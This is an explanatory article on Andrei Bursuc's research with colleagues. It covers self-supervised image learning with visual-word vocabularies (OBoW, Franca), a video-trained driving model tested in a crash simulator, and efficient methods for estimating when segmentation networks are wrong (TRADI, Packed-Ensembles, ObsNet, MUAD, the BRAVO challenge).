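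The clustered vocabulary, the assignment of each vector to its nearest word and the count of words regardless of position all come directly from the technique Bursuc used in the TRECVID competitions.

The retrieval systems computed their vectors, RootSIFT descriptors, by a fixed formula at distinctive points, while the 2020 method takes vectors from a trained network at every cell of a regular grid. The bigger difference is in how the histogram is used. In the older technique it is the final description of the image, as *From Image to Text Classification* (2017) explains, and a search program stores it and compares it with others. Gidaris and colleagues use it only as a training target. After training they discard the vocabulary and keep the network, whose output, 2,048 numbers in the ImageNet version, describes an image.

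Position also mattered less than in retrieval, where adding directions to descriptors improved the search. When Gidaris and colleagues added separate histograms for the four quarters of the image to the one for the whole, accuracy on CIFAR-100 went from 71.5% to 71.3%. A histogram may be a good prediction target even if it is too crude to describe an image well.

### A vocabulary that changes during training

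In the 2020 method, the second network ends up better than the one that sets its targets, but it keeps learning from that weaker network until the next round begins. *OBoW* (Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at CVPR in 2021, removed the separate rounds.

In *OBoW* the network that produces the targets (the teacher) and the one that predicts them (the student) start from random values and improve together. After each training step, the program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's:

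teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

α starts at 0.99 and rises to 1, so the teacher changes slowly. Its features still drift, which soon makes a fixed vocabulary useless. The program therefore keeps a queue of 8,192 words. Each new image contributes one word, the average of a random three-by-three neighbourhood in the teacher's grid, and the oldest words drop out.

This creates a problem for the student, whose output layer normally has one fixed set of weights per word. If word 17 changes from meaning a wheel to meaning foliage, its weights become wrong. Gidaris and colleagues added a small network that computes the weights from the word's vector, so a new word gets suitable weights at once. Without this network, the student scored 0.1% on 1,000 classes, the same as guessing. They also let each cell count partly towards several words, which softens the cluster borders that had caused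 problems in retrieval.

In tests on a fifth of ImageNet, replacing the student's single large crop with a smaller one, covering less than 60% of the image, raised its score from 31.39% to 45.86%. Using several crops and adding a second set of words from an earlier layer raised it to 50.89%. The 2020 method scored 41.30% on the same data and 43.59% with the smaller crop, so part of the improvement over that method comes from better cropping rather than the changing vocabulary.

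The table compares networks of the same design after training on all of ImageNet. SwAV, a leading rival method at the time, predicts clusters of whole images. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The first two scores are accuracies of a single layer on frozen features. The last is average precision at finding objects after further training with labels.

| First training | Epochs | ImageNet | Places205 (scenes) | VOC (objects) |
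|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 100 | 76.5 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Bags of words, 2020 | 325 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 55.8 |
| SwAV | 200 | 72.7 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| *OBoW* | 200 | 73.8 | 56.8 | 57.9 |

*OBoW* outperformed training with ImageNet's labels on scene and object tasks, but on ImageNet itself it trailed both training with labels and the longer run of SwAV. The result closest to the industrial problem used labels for 1% of ImageNet, about a dozen images per class. A model trained with *OBoW* and then on those labels had the right class among its top five predictions 82.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same labels.

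### Franca

Gidaris, Bursuc and others then combined such vocabularies with hidden image patches in MOCA, which Bursuc lists under 2024. In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) used clustering at a much larger scale. Bursuc and Yuki Asano are joint last authors, and CVPR accepted the paper for 2026. The smallest Franca model learned from 13 million images in ImageNet-21K, and the two larger ones from about 600 million web images in LAION-COCO, without their captions.

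Franca builds on Meta's DINOv2, in which a student network also predicts the cluster assignments of a slowly changing teacher network. Any single clustering is somewhat arbitrary, since one could group cars by maker, colour or year. Venkataramanan and colleagues therefore cluster at five levels. The finest level uses the whole feature vector, and the others use only its first half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth, with fewer clusters each time. The shorter vectors must encode the broad distinctions, and a user with limited memory can store only these shorter vectors.

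They also found that many clusters in DINOv2 depended more on a patch's position in the image than on its content. To correct this, they train a linear predictor of a patch's row and column, then subtract each feature vector's component along the two directions the predictor uses. After eight repetitions, they fold the correction into the network's last layer, so it adds no computing time.

In the fairest comparison, which used the same data and settings for both methods, the large Franca model beat DINOv2 by 84.5% to 84.0% on ImageNet, and by 68.0 to 64.2 at following an object's outline through a video. Against the DINOv2 models that Meta released, Franca's largest model ties at 86.0% on ImageNet, but its large model trails by 84.9% to 86.3%, and by 64.3% to 74.4% on drawings and other unusual renderings. Meta had trained its smaller models, including the large one, to imitate its largest,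 while Franca's smaller models were not trained this way. Venkataramanan and colleagues also lacked the computing power to give their largest model its final training on high-resolution images. They describe the later DINOv3 as a significant advance.

The Franca release includes the weights, training code, downloadable data and intermediate checkpoints. The paper calls Franca the first fully open model of its kind to perform this well. OpenCLIP gets the same marks for openness in the paper's table, so the claim is strongest for models that learn from images without text.

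### Learning to drive from video

VaViM, from the same year, again uses visual words but keeps their order. It divides each video frame into 576 cells and replaces each cell with the nearest of 16,384 learned codes. A network then learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts text. Bartoccioni and colleagues trained it on more than 1,700 hours of dashcam video from YouTube, then on a mix that added about 100 hours from two driving datasets.

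VaVAM adds a module that proposes the car's path for the next three seconds. The module learns by imitating the paths human drivers took in the recordings, so nobody has to label objects. The paper lists each person's role, which is rare in Bursuc's publications. Bursuc was one of four senior advisers, while Florent Bartoccioni led the project and did the core work with Elias Ramzi. The team released the code and weights for every model size.

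The main test was NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts cars into dangerous situations. When another vehicle approached head-on, VaVAM, which uses only a front camera, crashed in 56.8% of runs. Two established systems, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 78.8% and 73.6%, although they were trained on hand-labelled data and used cameras all around the car. But across all situations, VAD crashed less often than VaVAM, in 50.7% of runs against 57.9%. VaVAM rarely braked hard or stopped, even for a bus standing in the road. With stationary obstacles it crashed in 41.4% of runs, while a car following a simple rule to brake for any detected object ahead crashed in fewer than 10%.

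More training did not solve this. Larger models predicted more realistic video and stayed closer to the human drivers' recorded paths, but in the head-on test the smallest model with the least driving data crashed in only 44.4% of runs. Bartoccioni and colleagues suspect that the larger models follow the intended path too rigidly to swerve. But the smallest model also strayed furthest from that path, and the simulator's safety score does not penalise straying. A faulty version that avoided the road entirely scored above 4 out of 5. The smallest model may therefore have avoided some crashes only because it steered poorly.

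## Estimating when a network is likely to be wrong

A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. The network gives each class a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1, and engineers usually take the highest as its confidence. That probability can be high even for an object that belongs to none of the classes, like the mattress on the motorway. *TRADI* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that was not trained on plastic bags and classifies one as a rock with high probability.

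A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If rain has blurred a distant shape, for example, more training will not recover the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If it has rarely seen plastic bags, training it on more pictures of them would reduce this uncertainty.

An ensemble can help to tell these apart. Several networks of the same design start from different random values and learn from the same data, and a program averages their predictions. They tend to agree on familiar things, but nothing in their training makes them agree about a plastic bag. Suppose two of four networks give the bag 0.9 for rock and 0.1 for road, and the other two give the reverse. Each is confident, but the average is 0.5 for both classes. With a blurred image, all four might give 0.5 and 0.5, which has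 the same average. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, separates the two cases, because it is highest when a prediction is evenly spread:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the bag and zero for the blurred image.

The standard version, called Deep Ensembles, trains every network separately. Four networks need four times as much training, memory and computation as one, and are hard to run in a car. Bursuc and Gianni Franchi, of the engineering school ENSTA Paris, have tried several ways to get the same benefit with fewer resources. Bursuc lists nine papers with Franchi, published between 2020 and 2024.

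### Many networks from one training run

*TRADI*, which appeared at ECCV in 2020, gets its ensemble from a single training run. Training changes each of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) many thousands of times, and normally only the final values survive. *TRADI* also keeps a running estimate of each weight's mean and variance, using a Kalman filter, a standard way to follow a moving quantity through noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the new mean:

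μ(t) = μ(t − 1) − η g(t)

Here g is the gradient of the error with respect to that weight and η is the step size. The filter then corrects the prediction using the weight's actual value, which it treats as a noisy measurement of the mean. It estimates the variance in a similar way. After training, the program typically draws 20 sets of weights from bell curves with these means and variances, and averages the predictions of the resulting networks.

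In one test, Franchi and colleagues removed the labels for pedestrians, bicycles and cars from a set of street scenes, trained on the rest, and measured how well each method detected the missing classes. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, then measured the share of familiar pixels flagged by mistake. This was 65.1% for a single network, 55.3% for a full ensemble and 57.7% for *TRADI*. Training took 30 minutes for the single network, five hours for the ensemble and 41 minutes for *TRADI*.

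This saves work only in training, because the car would still have to run every network the program draws. *TRADI* also did less well in later tests by the same group, which used a different segmentation network. It had more false alarms than the single network on both datasets (38.3% against 35.7%, and 36.9% against 28.8%), and it segmented the familiar classes less accurately.

Those tests come from *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2020), which was published in TPAMI in 2024. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of one value, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of networks drawn from those distributions. To keep the calculation manageable, most researchers assume that the weights vary independently, although weights in a trained network depend on one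 another.

The group's answer builds on BatchEnsemble, an earlier method in which all the members share one large matrix of weights, W. Member j multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix made from two vectors of its own:

Wⱼ = W ∘ (rⱼ sⱼᵀ)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries, but each member adds only 2,000 numbers. Franchi and colleagues attached a small network to each layer that compresses rⱼ into a short code, varies the code at random and expands it into a new rⱼ. The entries of the new rⱼ vary together because they come from the same code.

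With four members, the method took 1.33 times as long to train as a single network and 2.71 times as long to process an image, while a full ensemble took four times as long for both. Its best results were on small photographs corrupted by noise and blur, where its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy than the full ensemble's. The full ensemble was better at detecting unfamiliar images. On clean photographs, the method classified 95.0% correctly, compared with 96.3% for the single network.

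On StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes with 250 kinds of unknown object, one variant matched the full ensemble, with false-alarm rates of 30.0% and 30.3%. On BDD-Anomaly, a set of real photographs with trains and motorcycles as the unknown objects, the single network, the ensemble and the new variant all scored between 28.5% and 28.8%, so by this measure even the full ensemble gained almost nothing over the single network.

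### Packed-Ensembles

In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Laurent, Lafage and colleagues put several small networks inside one network of ordinary size. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2023, with Bursuc as second-to-last author and Franchi as last.

In a convolutional network, each output channel of a layer depends on every input channel. A layer with C₁ input channels, C₂ output channels and filters of s by s pixels therefore has C₁ × C₂ × s² weights. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own group. If the groups stay apart through all the layers, they form separate networks that a graphics processor can compute in one pass.

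Dividing a network into M members leaves each of them narrow and weak, so Laurent and colleagues first widen the whole network by a factor α. They can also split each member's channels into γ subgroups to save more weights. The number of weights in a layer is then:

M × (αC₁ / M) × (αC₂ / M) × s² / γ = (α² / Mγ) × C₁ × C₂ × s²

For α = 2, M = 4 and γ = 1, the factor α²/(Mγ) is 1, so the four members together need as many weights as the original network. For example, a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. Doubling its width gives 512 input and output channels, or 128 of each per member. Each member then has 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights, and the four together have 589,824, the same as the original layer. With γ = 2, the total halves to 294,912.

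The measured sizes agree with the formula. One large network had 36.55 million parameters, and 36.62 million as a packed ensemble with γ = 1. The small excess probably comes mostly from the last layer, where every member scores all 100 classes. With γ = 2, the ensembles in the table below are only about a third smaller than the single network, not half, because Laurent and colleagues left some layers without subgroups and avoided subgroups of fewer than 64 channels.

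Different random starting values were enough to keep the members from becoming nearly identical, although they all receive the same images at the same time. In some runs, even small irregularities in how the computer carried out the training were enough.

The table compares ResNet-50, a common design, as a single network, a packed ensemble of four and a full ensemble of four. The images are small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, the gap is 0.1. To measure false alarms, the researchers mixed in photographs of digits, set the threshold to catch 95% of the digits, and counted the ordinary images that were also flagged.

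| Classes | Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | False alarms | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single | 95.1% | 0.031 | 23.6% | 23.52 | 1.30 |
| 10 | Packed | 95.9% | 0.008 | 14.4% | 14.55 | 1.00 |
| 10 | Full ensemble | 96.0% | 0.008 | 15.5% | 94.08 | 5.19 |
| 100 | Single | 78.3% | 0.089 | 57.6% | 23.70 | 1.30 |
| 100 | Packed | 81.2% | 0.020 | 56.5% | 15.55 | 1.00 |
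| 100 | Full ensemble | 80.9% | 0.026 | 52.5% | 94.82 | 5.19 |

On these tests the packed ensemble did about as well as the full ensemble while using roughly a sixth of the parameters. It saves less time than the operation counts suggest, because current hardware does not run grouped convolutions as efficiently as it could. The method also needs a network large enough to divide. With the smaller ResNet-18 and 100 classes, the packed version had slightly more false alarms than the single network.

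The results on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, were more mixed. For ResNet-50, Laurent and colleagues set α to 3, which by their formula gave the packed ensemble 2.25 times as many weights in most layers as the single network. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 77.9% against 77.8%, while the full ensemble reached 79.2%. Its calibration error was worse than the single network's, at 0.180 against 0.121. But when the unfamiliar images were pictures of textures, the packed ensemble's false alarm rate was 43.7%, compared with 68.6% for the single network and 62.1% for the full ensemble. Part of the gain over the single network may come from the scoring, because the group used disagreement for both ensembles and plain confidence for the single network, but this can't explain the lead over the full ensemble.

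Bursuc and his six co-authors write that the approach "is not ready for deployment in safety-critical systems" and would first need much more testing, including on rare situations and deliberate attacks.

### A second network that predicts errors

Valeo.ai also tried to detect errors without an ensemble. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) left the segmentation network unchanged and trained a second network, ObsNet, to estimate for each pixel the probability that the first had chosen the wrong class. ObsNet has a similar design to the segmentation network and receives the image, the first network's output and several of the first network's intermediate results. Without the intermediate results, ObsNet's main score in one test fell from 89.1% to 74.4%.

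A good segmentation network makes few mistakes on its training images, so ObsNet has little to learn from. Besnier and colleagues therefore slightly altered a region of random shape in each training image to make the segmentation network fail there, and trained ObsNet to mark the errors. They limited the changes to a region because an unknown object also fills only part of a scene. The simpler option of training the segmentation network itself on the altered images lowered its accuracy on all three datasets they tried.

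Their main score is the chance that a method ranks a trustworthy pixel above an untrustworthy one, so guessing would give 50%. They compared ObsNet with an ensemble of three networks and with MC Dropout, which runs one network repeatedly (here 50 times), randomly switching off different parts each time.

| Dataset | Network's own confidence | Ensemble of three | MC Dropout | ObsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
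| Street scenes with pasted-in animals | 83.2% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| StreetHazards (simulated) | 80.8% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| BDD-Anomaly (real) | 80.1% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

ObsNet's lead over MC Dropout is less than a point everywhere, so its main advantage is that it ran 21 times as fast. It still roughly doubles the computing and memory that the segmentation network needs, which Besnier and colleagues admit is not ideal for real-time use. As with the Bayesian network, the gains were smallest on real photographs. They shrank further with a better segmentation network, where ObsNet scored 83.0%, compared with 81.4% for the network's own confidence.

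### MUAD

Nobody can label a photograph with the right amount of uncertainty, so researchers test these methods indirectly, by giving networks difficult images and checking whether their confidence falls. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides 10,413 computer-generated street scenes for such tests. The software simulates the light, individual raindrops and the camera's sensor, so the researchers could control how heavy the fog or snow was and still know the correct class of every pixel.

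The training images show only normal weather and leave out nine kinds of object, including bears, cows, motorcycles and rubbish bags. The test images add the missing objects, medium or heavy bad weather, or both. Franchi and colleagues treat the weather as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and the unknown objects as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Fog hides detail, but a network trained on foggy scenes would probably cope better, so some of the uncertainty fog causes is also epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge.

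In normal weather, a common segmentation network scored 68.9% on mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over the classes. In heavy bad weather it scored 22.5%, and its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.457. An ensemble hardly helped, with 23.9% and 0.450. SegFormer, a newer type of network, did better without an ensemble, scoring 30.0% with a calibration error of 0.240. The first network's confidence also became less useful for noticing unknown objects in heavy bad weather, when a driver would most need a warning. Its ranking score on that task fell from 86% in clear weather to 60%, not far above guessing.

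Carmakers would not normally train a system on clear weather alone, so these drops are weak evidence of how a finished product would perform. Rendered fog may also be easier or harder for a network than real fog.

### The BRAVO challenge

Bursuc organised a broader test in 2024 with Tuan-Hung Vu and Eduardo Valle of valeo.ai. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100 submissions. Two of the six sets of test images show real scenes, one in fog, rain, snow and darkness and the other with objects rarely seen on roads. The other four are edited versions of ordinary street photographs, with added raindrops on the lens, light flares, unfamiliar objects, or random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement.

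One score covers familiar classes and combines accuracy with several measures of how well confidence matches correctness. Another measures how well a model detects unknown objects. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a low score on either reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An entry with 66.3 on familiar classes and 22.5 on unknown objects got 33.6, compared with an ordinary average of 44.4. The table shows selected results for models trained for the task on a single dataset, Cityscapes. The organisers provided SegFormer and ObsNet as baselines.

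| Entry | Final score | Familiar classes | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear layer | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| PixOOD | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 61.1 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| SegFormer | 47.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| ObsNet | 45.3 | 51.5 | 40.5 |

The winners, from Eindhoven University of Technology, used no special method for estimating uncertainty. They took DINOv2, the large self-supervised model that Franca builds on, added one simple layer to turn its features into classes, and trained the result on Cityscapes. They measured the network's confidence by the highest probability it gave any class, which is the weak baseline in the papers above. The pretraining accounts for much of the result. The smallest DINOv2 model scored 69.9, while a network of the same size pretrained on ImageNet's labels scored 54.1.

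This weakens the case for the special methods, but BRAVO didn't test all of them. None of the best entries used a packed ensemble or combined several DINOv2 models. The ensemble in the table, from McGill University, mixed networks of two older designs. On familiar classes, it ranked correct pixels above wrong ones 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than the winner's 91.4%. It did worse on unknown objects and on calibration, where its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 53 percentage points, compared with the winner's 2. ObsNet also ranked correct pixels above wrong ones more reliably than SegFormer, by 87.8% to 77.2%, but did worse on unknown objects. The comparison is rough because the two use different segmentation networks, but it is consistent with ObsNet having learned from errors rather than from unknown objects.

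Even the winner would be hard to use in a car as it stands. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects, it also flagged 12.9% of the others, which is too many false alarms for a car to brake at each one. A real system could compare successive frames or check with another sensor, but BRAVO scores images one at a time. The organisers also chose or edited the images to be difficult, so the scores don't measure how often such failures would happen in normal driving, or whether a warning would come early enough to act on.

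Vu, Valle and Bursuc write that the result may for a time draw researchers away from elaborate designs and towards better pretrained models. They don't think larger models will be enough, and the results support this, since DINOv2's largest version scored 76.1, slightly below the next size down at 77.2. They argue that reliable segmentation also needs better ways to use what pretrained models have learned. Franchi and Bursuc had addressed a related problem earlier that year in *Make Me a BNN*, a CVPR paper on estimating uncertainty from already trained networks.
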